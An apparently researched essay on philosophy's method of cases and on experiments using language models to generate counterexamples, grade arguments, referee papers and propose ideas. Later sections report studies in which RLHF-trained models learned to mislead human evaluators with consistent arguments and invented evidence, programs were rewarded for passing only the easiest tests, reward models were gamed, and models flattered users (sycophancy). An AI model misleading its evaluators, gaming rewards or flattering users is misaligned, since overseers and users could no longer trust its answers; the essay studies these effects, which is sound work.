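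More recent work suggests that the verdict is widespread but varies in strength. *Registered Replication Report*, a project by many laboratories, found that people attributed knowledge more often in ordinary cases of justified true belief than in Gettier cases, but the size of the gap depended on the story. In *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey compared cases where the person's evidence is genuine with cases where it only appears to be. People are generally less willing to attribute knowledge when the evidence is only apparent, but some results differed between the two countries.

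Defenders of the method of cases can reasonably reply that, although many verdicts are unstable, they can rely on only the strongest ones. Williamson points out that philosophers don't normally accept a verdict until most of the people whose work it affects have found it persuasive for themselves, which weeds out personal quirks. If we treated only five verdicts as fatal, and each had a 1% chance of being wrong, a true theory would survive all five about 95% of the time. On this approach, the stopped clock case would still count heavily against the traditional analysis of knowledge, but nobody would reject a theory because of the fake barn case.

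Strong, widely shared intuitions can also be wrong, which weakens the reply. The logician Gottlob Frege based his system on an axiom that, as Weatherson notes, seems true. It roughly implies that every condition determines a collection of the things that meet it. Bertrand Russell then considered the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it isn't. Mathematicians could see that the axiom was false because it led to this contradiction. If a verdict about knowledge or morality were wrong but consistent with everything else we believed, no contradiction would expose it.

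Williamson worries about errors of this sort, which come from rules of thumb that all humans use. These errors would also violate the assumption behind the 12% figure, because a single bad rule could produce the same mistake in a dozen cases. A philosopher who allowed four conflicts would then still reject the true theory. Studying more cultures can't solve this problem, since people in all of them would make the same mistake. But the problem matters less if we only want to know what people ordinarily mean by "know", because their agreement is then much closer to what we are trying to find out.

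### Views that few people attack

Even if every verdict were correct, survival would depend on how hard critics had tried. Suppose a theory is as likely to be true as false, and each serious attempt to refute it has a 5% chance of succeeding if it is false and none if it is true. A false theory would survive five attempts about 77% of the time, but 40 attempts only about 13% of the time. So a theory that has survived all five attempts to refute it is about 56% likely to be true, while one that has survived all 40 is about 89% likely to be true.

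Philosophers can count the published counterexamples to a theory, but not the people who looked for one and gave up. The number who look probably depends heavily on how fashionable the theory is. A young philosopher can make her name by refuting a widely discussed theory, but may be unable to publish a refutation of an obscure one. The famous theory therefore collects many objections, while the obscure one appears to have none. A language model could easily attack neglected theories, if its objections were any good. Critics also tend to share their field's assumptions, so even 40 attempts may all miss the same weakness.

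The traditional analysis of knowledge may have seemed free of counterexamples because hardly anyone was looking for them. As Ballantyne retells the folklore, philosophers accepted the analysis from Plato until 1963, although Russell had arguably exposed the mistake decades earlier. Russell published the case of the stopped clock in 1948, but he used it only to show that a true belief need not be knowledge. The analysis kept its reputation for another fifteen years, even though a counterexample was already in print.

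## Experiments with language models as philosophers and judges

Language models can produce thousands of counterexamples, even to theories that few philosophers attack. A *model judge*, a language model that grades arguments or papers in place of a person, could then decide which counterexamples to keep. Researchers have tried language models in both roles. They have compared model judges with philosophers because nobody can compare either with the right answers.

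### The Counterexample Game

Philosophy graduate students sometimes play a game in which one person defines a concept, another looks for a case the definition gets wrong, and the first revises the definition. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models play it. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple starting definition for each of 20 concepts, such as friend, weed, lying and forgiving. One copy of a model then described a counterexample, another copy revised the definition, and they repeated this many times. The copy revising the definition was told not to change the subject, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions.

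In the longest chains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. In others, Claude Opus 4.5 played both parts for ten rounds. It was also the model judge for all the chains. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may well do better.

One chain began with the definition "A game is an activity done for fun." The first counterexample was a stressed professional who isn't enjoying the poker she plays. Poker is still a game, so Opus and all five human raters accepted the case, and the definition needed a repair. The next counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules, which the repaired definition excluded. Opus accepted this case too, on the grounds that psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all count make-believe as a game. Four of the five humans said that it isn't a game without rules, so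 the definition was right to exclude it. If they are correct, widening the definition to admit make-believe would make it worse. (They may not be correct. English speakers do talk about games of make-believe, and the fifth rater thought it plausible to count them.)

Five human raters (Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students) judged 60 of Opus's counterexamples from early rounds, without knowing which round each came from. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%. Of the 300 human verdicts, 108 differed from Opus's, and in 96 of those the human rejected a counterexample that Opus had accepted.

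These figures imply that a human rater accepted about 47% of the counterexamples Opus accepted and about 10% of those it rejected. A philosopher could therefore discard the counterexamples Opus rejected and lose about one in eight of those she would have accepted. She would still have to read the rest, because she would reject about half of them.

The humans didn't agree much with each other either. Kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, about as low as the figures for journal referees. It averaged about 0.27 between two humans and 0.33 between a human and Opus, even though the human pairs gave the same verdict more often (68% of the time, compared with 64%). Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when both raters reject most cases and was lower for the human–Opus pairs because Opus accepted so many more. A judge can therefore accept far too many cases and still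 have a kappa that compares well with those between humans.

Opus also gave longer and more formal reasons. It quoted clauses of the definition and suggested refinements, whereas a human rater might just write "classic!". A reader who saw only the explanations might easily have trusted the wrong judge.

Over the 50-round chains, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's accuracy ratings rose modestly in the first two rounds and then levelled off, while its conciseness ratings fell from 4.9 out of 5 to 1.7. The later definitions tended to read like lists of special cases, much like the overfitted analyses of knowledge that Williamson criticizes.

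The definitions' rated accuracy hardly changed after the second round, although the share of counterexamples that Opus accepted as valid fell from 48% at the start of these chains to 9% at the end. Judging the definitions by how well they survived objections would therefore suggest a large improvement that the accuracy ratings don't show. The models had to produce a counterexample every time, even if they couldn't find a good one, and each bad one led to another repair. But the accuracy ratings are only Opus's opinion, and no human rated the definitions.

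Some repairs undid earlier ones. In the chains that Opus played alone, the requirement that an expert understand principles, and not just know a lot, was added and removed about four times per chain. But nearly every definition of forgiving kept the idea of giving up resentment. Drucker and Mahowald also found that some concepts were consistently easier to attack than others. Opus accepted 55% of the counterexamples to definitions of "neighbour" and only 12% of those to definitions of "mistake". They attribute this to something about the concepts, but every chain for a concept started from the same definition by Drucker, so it could also reflect how good that definition was.

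Showing the models all the earlier counterexamples and repairs made almost no difference. Drucker and Mahowald suspect that a preference for long texts may have led the models to treat longer definitions as better, so correcting for it might help. A deeper problem may be that there is nothing to check a repair against. *The Unfinishable Map*, a self-published paper about using a coding agent to write philosophy, points out that such agents can run a program, see which tests fail and try again, and that philosophy has no equivalent.

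Drucker and Mahowald say that human philosophers, unlike the models, do produce better analyses over long periods. They acknowledge that a fair comparison would require people to play the same game under the same rules. After 50 rounds in one sitting, people might also end up with long definitions and silly counterexamples.

### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

Model judges might do better if asked more careful questions than whether a counterexample is valid. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of philosophical and political texts and rated them by hand. They focus on questions with no accessible right answer and no widely accepted method for finding one, but on which people can make progress by arguing. They argue that arguments on such questions are easier to grade than conclusions. They think grading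 is easier still when raters can see what the argument responds to and, sometimes, when raters score its qualities separately.

Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob objects that it has a problem when welfare is infinite. We can't settle whether utilitarianism is true, but we can say that Bob's objection is sensible if Alice has overlooked the problem, and nearly irrelevant if she has limited her theory to finite cases. People who disagree about utilitarianism could agree on both points.

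One of the texts in the dataset is about the gap between "is" and "ought", the idea that no moral conclusion follows from purely factual premises. The text claims to bridge it:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the argument fails because its first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and a person who thinks nobody has any moral obligations could accept it. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. According to another critique, the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, because if all Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, we ought to do whatever she thinks we ought to do. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

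Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique a score of 0.9 and called it excellent. It noticed that the premise only describes a belief, but still concluded that the "ought" inside the belief was enough to refute the argument. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought.

The three raters agree almost perfectly here, and their reason for rejecting the first critique is hard to dispute. Their verdict on the second is less secure. A defender of the argument could reply that "everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true" doesn't become a moral claim just because one of her beliefs is moral, any more than it becomes a claim about gardening if she has a belief about roses. Whether the reply works depends on what makes a claim moral, which is part of the original dispute, so the raters could be wrong about the grade despite their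 agreement.

The raters scored each critique for several qualities, all from 0 to 1. *Centrality* is how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false, and *strength* is how far the critique refutes those claims. *Correctness* is the proportion of the critique that is true, and *clarity* is how precisely a careful reader can tell what it means. Raters also judged how much irrelevant material it contained and whether it stuck to one issue. Centrality and strength matter mainly through their product,

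p = centrality × strength,

which means that someone who had fully believed the position should lower their confidence from 1 to 1 − p. A critique that half refutes a claim on which half the position depends would have p = 0.25, and leave confidence at 75%.

The scoring instructions exclude professional opinion. A critique gets a strength of 0 if its only objection is that most philosophers reject the view. Consensus may still affect the score indirectly, because raters rely on their own sense of which premises are plausible, and they may have picked that up from colleagues.

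Cooper and colleagues tested how far raters agree by having four people independently rate the same 52 critiques and two others rate some of them. The raters then met for seven or eight hours to discuss their differences, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. The measure of disagreement was roughly the average gap between scores, with more weight on the overall score and on centrality times strength. Raters differed from the final group average by 0.08 to 0.13 before discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. GPT-5, the best of the models tested, differed by 0.17, but it did not take part in the discussion, and its scores, unlike the raters', were not included in the average.

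People can come to agree through discussion because one of them notices something the others missed, or because one of them is persuasive. Cooper and colleagues report that most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the text or different ideas of how much detail a critique needs, which suggests that much of the movement toward agreement was legitimate. Raters with opposite views about one critique's conclusion agreed closely about the critique's strength. The thesis would predict this, but it is only one case.

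Three large disagreements remained after the meetings. One concerned a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, only their ability to use it, since nobody loses freedom unless others interfere. The critique's example is a pair of people, one born without legs and one whose legs were removed by the government soon after birth. According to the critique, it is odd to call only the first one free to walk. Four raters gave it overall scores from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling they found the example. Another disagreement concerned a critique of a proposal to move households so that every district has the same ethnic mix. The objection was that people have a right to choose where they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because raters disagreed about whether the proposal already accounted for this objection.

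The thesis is therefore more plausible for some arguments than for others. Raters can agree that an objection rests on a misreading of its target or proves less than its author claims. But when an objection depends on an intuition, they have to decide whether they share it, which is often close to deciding the original question. Cooper and colleagues found that intuitions caused far less disagreement than interpretation did, but they concede that other raters might have produced different results. People who work together on similar topics probably share more intuitions than two random philosophers.

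Their second thesis is that grading arguments helps people reach conclusions. It surely does, but readers still have to work out how the arguments combine. Suppose two critiques of the same position each have p = 0.5. A reader's confidence in the position should fall to about 25% if the critiques make separate points, but only to 50% if they make the same point in different words. The reader also has to weigh arguments on the other side, and the dataset has no grade for the outcome of a whole debate.

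Cooper and colleagues tested whether models could rank critiques of a text in the same order as Cooper had. The penalty for getting a pair in the wrong order was the difference between Cooper's scores for the two, so ranking a terrible critique above a superb one drew a much larger penalty than swapping two with similar scores. GPT-5's average penalty was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Random guessing should incur about half the maximum penalty, so GPT-5's was roughly 23% of the maximum. Newer and larger models generally did better, but letting a model reason at length before answering didn't reliably help. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where they can check answers, and that it doesn't carry over to judging critiques.

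The same models do much worse on absolute scores. On a measure that penalizes large errors heavily, only a few of the leading models beat a judge that gives every critique the dataset's average score, a little over 0.3. This is partly because the measure penalizes a judge that is often wrong less if its scores stay near the middle. But someone who wanted to know whether a particular objection was strong, and not just which of two was better, couldn't take most of these models' scores at face value.

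Cooper and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the dataset. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and most had no second rater, so a model that matches the ratings has largely learned to predict one person's judgments. She also rechecked her biggest disagreements with the best model judges, which might have moved a few scores towards the models' views. About half the critiques came from models, and these were disproportionately weak, while long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong. Raters couldn't see who had written a critique but could often tell. A model judge could therefore score well by recognising the researchers' prose style without understanding the arguments.

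### Ideas and essays before human readers

In other tests, philosophers judge what models write without a definition of what makes it good. *The Unfinishable Map* cites one in which experts on the philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to pick out his real answers from a language model's imitations. They succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The imitations were fairly convincing, but a convincing imitation can still contain a bad argument.

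Jacob Pfau's question on the prediction site Manifold, *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, let people bet on the result of a test he planned for late 2025. In the test, three judges who have philosophy degrees or are studying for one each read four short summaries of unfamiliar ideas, three from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and one from an AI system. They rank the ideas by how impressive each would be if a peer had come up with it. The AI passes if at least two of the judges don't rank its idea last.

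After a commenter pointed out that Pfau could help the AI by picking dull encyclopedia entries, Pfau had the judges choose entries for one another. The summaries also describe earlier work on each topic so that judges can see how original an idea is, and ideas already in the literature don't count. But Pfau would pick the AI's ideas to give it the best chance, so the test measures an AI system together with a person of good taste.

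The AI doesn't have to be as good as the encyclopedia to pass. If its ideas were exactly as impressive as the others, it would avoid last place with a given judge 3/4 of the time, and pass overall with probability

3 × (3/4)² − 2 × (3/4)³ ≈ 0.84.

Pfau calculated that even an AI whose ideas beat an encyclopedia idea only a quarter of the time would have about a 60% chance of success. He thought this figure was too high, and one likely reason is that the calculation treats the three comparisons as independent, although they all involve the same AI idea. In mid-December 2025, while the instructions for judges were in draft, the market probability of success was 16%.

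Three people's rankings would be very noisy evidence. They would also measure impressiveness, and a false idea can be very impressive. The design does present famous ideas without their reputations. If a judge ranked a famous idea below a new one from a machine, the machine's idea might be excellent. Or the famous idea might owe its place in the encyclopedia to what other philosophers later built on it, which a one-page summary wouldn't show.

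Philosophers will judge whole essays in the first AI Philosophy Competition, which Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley are organising. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Daniel Greco. Each entrant may submit up to three original essays by 31 October 2026. AI must write most of each essay, though people may guide it, and entrants must explain how they produced it. The best essay will win $3,000, with smaller prizes for the next two and a further $5,000 for creative methods. Results are due at the end of January 2027.

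In *AI Philosophy Competition* (Leiter Reports, 2026), the philosopher Brian Leiter says he is ambivalent about the contest. He thinks the judges are good but skewed towards fairly technical areas, where language models might do better. Readers can check parts of an essay that applies probability theory to a puzzle, so a win for such an essay would be little evidence of how well models handle disputed premises.

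The judges will also know that every essay comes mainly from an AI. They can pick the best entry, but they can't reliably say how it compares with published philosophy unless they read comparable human essays under the same conditions. An entrant may have generated a hundred essays and submitted the best one, so part of the credit would belong to the entrant for choosing it. The reports on method should help show how much. It would also help if the organisers published each judge's scores, since experts tend to disagree most about which of the top papers is best.

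### What publication shows if a machine wrote the paper

Some philosophers argue that once AI can produce excellent papers, journals should seriously consider publishing them, because a good argument is good whoever or whatever produced it. Eric Schwitzgebel accepts that claim about arguments but still thinks journals should reject AI-written submissions. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes his argument that readers have limited time and need evidence about which evidence deserves their attention. He thinks an expert's decision to write something in carefully chosen words is such evidence. An expert's agreement with a machine's draft is weaker evidence, because people accept wording they would never have chosen.

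A commenter says that when a human author's reasoning was hard to follow, he used to assume that it made sense and was worth the effort. With a difficult passage from Claude, he has no idea whether there is anything to understand.

In the same discussion, Dale Miller objects that Schwitzgebel's point works better for unpublished drafts. He thinks publication in *Ethics* is such strong evidence that a paper is worth reading that the author's identity hardly matters. Another commenter replies that published papers vary a lot even at top journals, so it still helps to know that a respected philosopher wrote one. Miller agrees about respected philosophers but doubts that he should prefer a paper by an unknown human to one by an AI.

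Miller's argument depends on how accurate referees are. In the jury calculations, approval by two imaginary referees raised a paper's chance of being sound from 20% to about 58%. If only 5% of AI submissions are sound, approval by the same two referees raises an AI paper's chance only to about 22%, so readers would still have good reason to ask who wrote the paper. If referees approved 95% of sound papers and 1% of unsound ones, a paper with two approvals would almost certainly be sound whether a human or an AI wrote it, and Miller would be right.

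The 5% is made up, and the argument supports the opposite conclusion if AI papers become sounder on average than human ones. Schwitzgebel's case depends on his claim that human experts think "differently and better" than language models, which is a claim about current models. His case is also weaker in fields where readers can check the work directly. One commenter asks whether we would refuse to read an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. We wouldn't, but we could check that proof with a proof assistant, and there is no similar way to check whether an AI has explained consciousness.

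Journals may not be able to enforce a ban anyway. Eli Alshanetsky argues in the discussion that without a public way to verify authorship, editors would have to rely on pledges and their own sense of what sounds human, which would favour authors they already trust. Another commenter cites a study of 75,000 papers in which only 76 disclosed AI assistance, and says far more must have used it.

If readers can't tell which papers an AI wrote, AI submissions can make publication weaker evidence that any given paper is sound. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 human papers, 200 of them sound, and then also receives 1,000 AI papers, 50 of them sound. With the same referees, judging as accurately as before, the share of approved papers that are sound falls from 58% to 44%. Referees might also become less accurate, because they rely partly on signs such as fluent prose and a confident grasp of the literature.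 Human authors usually need years of study to acquire these, but a language model can produce them as easily for a bad argument as for a good one.

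## Experiments that train AI on approval

Nobody seems to have published a language model trained on philosophy's referee reports, citation counts or survey results. The nearest experiments use similar signals from machine learning and the natural sciences, or judgments of how well a model argues. In a few, researchers could also check whether the model's answers were correct, so we can see whether correctness rose with approval.

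### Rewarding predicted citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, taught one model to predict which papers attract citations and then used it to train another to propose research ideas. They define the potential impact of a paper p as its expected total of citations,

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …,

where cₜ(p) is the number of new citations in year t and E means the expected value. So when they report that a model proposes ideas with higher potential impact, they mean ideas that people would cite more.

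They started from 2.1 million preprints published up to 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same time. In each pair they labelled the more cited paper as the better one. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the larger count, so 20 against 12 would qualify but 100 against 80 would not. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics. (Philosophy appears only at the edges, in a small category for the history and philosophy of physics.)

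The next stage was to train the judge. It receives the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes some reasoning and picks one. A pick that matches the citation label scores 1, and any other scores 0. The judge answers eight times for each pair, and training makes the answers that score above the average of the eight more likely.

Finally, the judge supplies the reward for an idea generator. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. It does this eight times, the judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is

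r = comparisons won / 7.

The table shows how often the larger of the two main judges chose the more cited paper or, in the last row, the paper with better referee scores. The judge sees each pair in both orders and must choose that paper both times, so tossing a coin each time would score 25%.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs from the same period as the training data | 69.7% | 82.7% |
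| 904 pairs from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| 194 pairs from September to December 2025 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Physics pairs, for a judge trained only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| 160 pairs of biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| 611 pairs with very different referee scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |

The judge learned something general about what researchers cite. It can't have remembered the late 2025 papers, because they came out after the release of the model it was built on. Both papers in a pair shared a subfield and a rough date, so it didn't just learn to recognise popular fields or older papers. Tong and colleagues also tried pairs by the same computer scientist from the same three months, and pairs on closely related topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so a researcher's fame can't be the whole explanation. But much of the ability was there already, and GPT-5.4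 scored 81.6% on the first test without any special training.

The result for referee scores can be consistent with the NeurIPS finding that reviewers' scores hardly predicted the later citations of accepted papers. Tong and colleagues took their pairs from the top and bottom tenth of submissions to another conference, and dropped the papers on which referees disagreed most. A judge that gets these easy cases right may still rank good papers poorly.

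In one example, the judge correctly preferred a paper about an optimisation algorithm to one about generating training data, partly on the grounds that optimisation would last longer as a topic. This is a sensible way to forecast citations, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm works. The judge is given only abstracts, so it can't check proofs or experiments.

Tong and colleagues had three other language models vote on the generator's ideas. The trained generator's idea beat the untrained generator's for 81.5% of seed papers. However, the voters were told to pick the paper with the higher citation count, the same instruction the judge got during training. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with an ordinary model in place of the citation-trained judge, the generator still won 73.0% of the time. So most of the improvement came from producing ideas that language models tend to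 pick, and the citation data added less.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the proposed research to see whether it would succeed. Nobody published the ideas either, so we don't even know whether people would have cited them.

### Whose taste the reward represents

Votes by language models may also be a poor substitute for researchers' opinions. In *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two PhD students and three language models each rated 2,000 research ideas, and a separate reward model was trained on each rater's ratings. The reward model trained on Claude Haiku's ratings matched Gemini's preference between two ideas 91% of the time, but matched one student's preference only 46% of the time. The reward model trained on the other student's ratings matched the first student's preference 75% of the time. The language models seem to have shared a taste that the first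 student didn't. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the language models scored qualities such as novelty and feasibility, while the students just rated how much they liked each idea.

Gu and colleagues then trained an idea generator for each rater. They warn that a generator can exploit an imperfect reward model, for instance by describing old ideas in polished prose or claiming results from experiments nobody has run. To discourage this, another model rewrote every idea in neutral language before scoring, and the generator lost points for faults such as misrepresenting earlier work. The students preferred their own generator's idea to one from GPT-4.1, a much older model than today's best, in 36 of 60 comparisons. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the generators learned the students' preferences at all.

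Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to choose between pairs of proposals, and found sharply opposed preferences about the same pairs. The researchers disagreed most when each proposal was better in a different respect. A citation count combines the preferences of many researchers, so a generator trained on it may learn a taste that few of them share.

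One response is to give the model more information about the person judging. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trains reward models on scientists' choices between AI-generated hypotheses and includes each scientist's own ideas in the prompt. This should make the predictions more accurate, but it could also teach a generator to favor hypotheses that resemble what the scientist already thinks.

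*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) instead rewards a model for predicting which of two ideas does better when researchers test them. The model earns nothing for choosing a popular idea that does worse, though early attempts at reinforcement learning still produced incomplete reasoning and ways of gaming the reward. No experiment could provide this kind of reward for an analysis of knowledge.

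### Rewarding simulated referees

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a paper-writing model using rewards from a simulated referee. The referee was trained on more than 4,000 machine-learning papers and their reviews. It produced several reviews of each paper, each with a score from 1 to 10, and the average score was the reward. The writing model drafted three papers from the same list of references, and training made drafts like the highest-scoring one more probable than drafts like the lowest-scoring one.

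The simulated referee predicted scores fairly well. It was off by 0.92 points on average, measured against the other human reviewers of the same paper, while a single human reviewer was off by 1.16. A model can beat individual reviewers partly by giving scores near the middle, so the smaller error doesn't mean that it understood the papers better. It correctly predicted whether the conference would accept a paper 74% of the time, compared with 75% for individual humans.

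Weng and colleagues had the writing model invent its experimental results, because running real experiments would have slowed the training. The reward could therefore depend only on whether the paper looked like one that referees would approve, not on whether the reported results were true. Looking like such a paper includes having a plausible idea and a well-designed experiment.

Reinforcement learning raised the simulated referee's average score from 5.12 to 5.36. Choosing the best of 100 papers raised it to about 7.0, above the 5.7 that the simulated referee gave to papers that conferences had accepted. Three human experts read papers chosen this way and gave them an average of 4.8. Human referees at the conference that supplied the reviews had given accepted papers an average of 6.4.

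The simulated referee scored the selected papers 2.2 points higher than the experts did. This looks like the Goodhart effect, with selection finding papers that it scored higher than their quality justified. The experts may also have been stricter than conference referees, but strictness alone would probably have produced a similar gap for other papers. Weng and colleagues had the experts read papers by the AI Scientist, an earlier system not trained on the simulated referee's scores. Those papers got 4.3 from the simulated referee and 3.6 from the experts, a difference of 0.7 points.

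The experts preferred the selected papers to the AI Scientist's, so the score had some value. They didn't rate papers from the same model before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether that training improved the papers by human standards. They also couldn't check the invented results from the text, so their average soundness rating of 2.6 out of 4 reflects only how sound the papers seemed.

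Automated reviewers can approve unsound papers, and they can give a sound paper a higher score even when its substance hasn't improved. In *Review Arcade* (2026), automated rewriting that made only superficial changes raised model reviewers' overall scores for 36% of papers. *Review Arcade* does not settle whether human referees would also have given higher scores.

Much of the newer work trains models to review papers rather than write them. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) surveys these systems, which typically combine several rewards. *ReviewRL* (2025) rewards a model for giving a paper the same rating as human reviewers did, and for writing a review that a model judge prefers to a reference review. The paper describes reviewing as a task whose outcome is only partly verifiable, meaning that one can check the rating against the human rating. But this check shows only whether the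 model agrees with the human reviewers, who may be wrong.

*PaperCritic* (2026) comes closer to rewarding truth, because part of its reward depends on whether each point in the review is sound, but another model decides that. The trained reviewer's quality depended heavily on this model. When the researchers replaced it with a weaker one, the reviewer's coverage of the issues raised in the reference reviews fell by 17.8 percentage points.

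These systems tend to learn the easy parts of the reward first. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trains models to write reviews and to reply to them. Within the first 100 training steps, the models scored at or near the maximum for correct formatting and tool use. Their scores for substance, such as how specific a criticism was, kept improving until about step 800. An early rise in the total score could therefore reflect little more than better formatting.

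*RebuttalAgent* (2026) trains a model to write persuasive replies to referees, and the model grades its own reasoning and replies. The criteria for the reasoning include how accurately it profiles the referee and whether its strategy is sensible. A reply could score well on both criteria without being right. Such a model might well produce answers that let a philosophical theory survive an objection.

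### Rewarding human approval

The clearest evidence that approval and correctness can diverge comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models on human feedback and then tested them on questions with known answers. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer, with access to the passage. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it.

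For the reading task, one reward model was trained on the judgments of people who had assessed similar arguments without a time limit, and another on the public's choices between chatbot answers. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests available, because they had observed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
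|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, choices between chatbot answers | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. In the first, training the AI left evaluators less accurate than a coin toss, so a majority vote among them could be even less accurate, as in the jury calculations.

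Wen and colleagues checked some other explanations. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on those from before training. At least 71% of evaluators did worse in each case, so the rise in errors wasn't due to a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the problem came from what the reward measured rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

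Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted itself, sometimes defending one option and then choosing the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Both changes matter for philosophy, where readers rely heavily on consistency because they can check it.

The figures may not apply directly to philosophy referees, who have weeks to review a paper and know the subject, because these evaluators had only minutes to read a passage they had probably never seen. The models were also tiny by today's standards. Wen and colleagues didn't test more capable evaluators or whether more reading time would have removed the effect.

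Later researchers have tried to make it harder for a bad answer to win approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model solves a problem and another argues for or against the solution before a model judge. The paper reports that this reduces gaming of the reward when the feedback comes from AI. In a side experiment, the researchers rewarded the second model only for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and progress was slow. Even a debater rewarded for being right may find it hard to persuade the judge, and the researchers could use this reward only because they had the answers.

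### Arguing well and agreeing with the user

The experiment closest to philosophy uses moral dilemmas. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) hoped that rewarding a model for arguing better would make it judge better. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic program to confirm that, as each dilemma was described, the person facing it could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The model then argued about each dilemma from five points of view, including Kant's ethics and utilitarianism.

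For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers and then compared all 28 pairs in both orders. Its own overall preference was the reward. On a separate set of arguments that people had rated, the model agreed with them on 78.5% of the pairs where it gave the same verdict in both orders, and on 93.3% where people's preference was strongest. But its overall preference matched its verdict on rhetoric more often than its verdict on logic. The reverse was true for a larger model.

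Training changed how the model wrote. "Must" and "should" became much more common, sentences got shorter, and words such as "because" and "although" gave way to "thus". The effects on its judgments were mixed:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places, in difficult cases | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
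| Sides with the narrator, whichever party is narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable, out of five choices | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and the effect of the order of the options halved, but it did no better on the other measures. Its scores for fables fell slightly, and it became less consistent as a judge of arguments because it left 47% of the rated pairs undecided, up from 34%. The smaller order effect may therefore not be a sign of better judgment, even though philosophers' own verdicts shift with the order of cases.

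None of this measures moral truth. The dilemmas have no known answers, and the "correct" moral of a fable is just the traditional one, so a wrong answer may be more like misreading a story than making a moral mistake. The model is also small, and training it with a larger judge that gives more weight to logic might have produced better results.

Siding with whoever tells the story is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to say what its user wants to hear. Ethan Perez and colleagues tested for it in 2022 with questions from the PhilPapers surveys. According to *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), the model reads a few sentences about the user's life and beliefs, then answers a multiple-choice philosophy question. If it tells a theist that God exists and an atheist that God doesn't, we know that at least one answer is wrong, even if we don't know which. The test measures how much a model's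 answers depend on the user's views, so a model that gave everyone the same false answer would pass.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* reuses these questions and has a model score how much each answer flatters the user. In another task, a user asks for an opinion on some deliberately bad poems for a graduate school application, and a rating of 3 or more out of 5 counts as flattery. This task is closer to refereeing than the philosophy questions are, because the model has to judge a piece of work whose author hopes for a favorable opinion.

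Sycophancy can be reduced, but doing so can have side effects. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues showed the untrained model four carefully chosen examples, it sided with either narrator in 26.8% of cases, down from 45.3%. But it also accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts, up from about 5%. The model now told people they were in the wrong more often, while questioning their account of the problem less.

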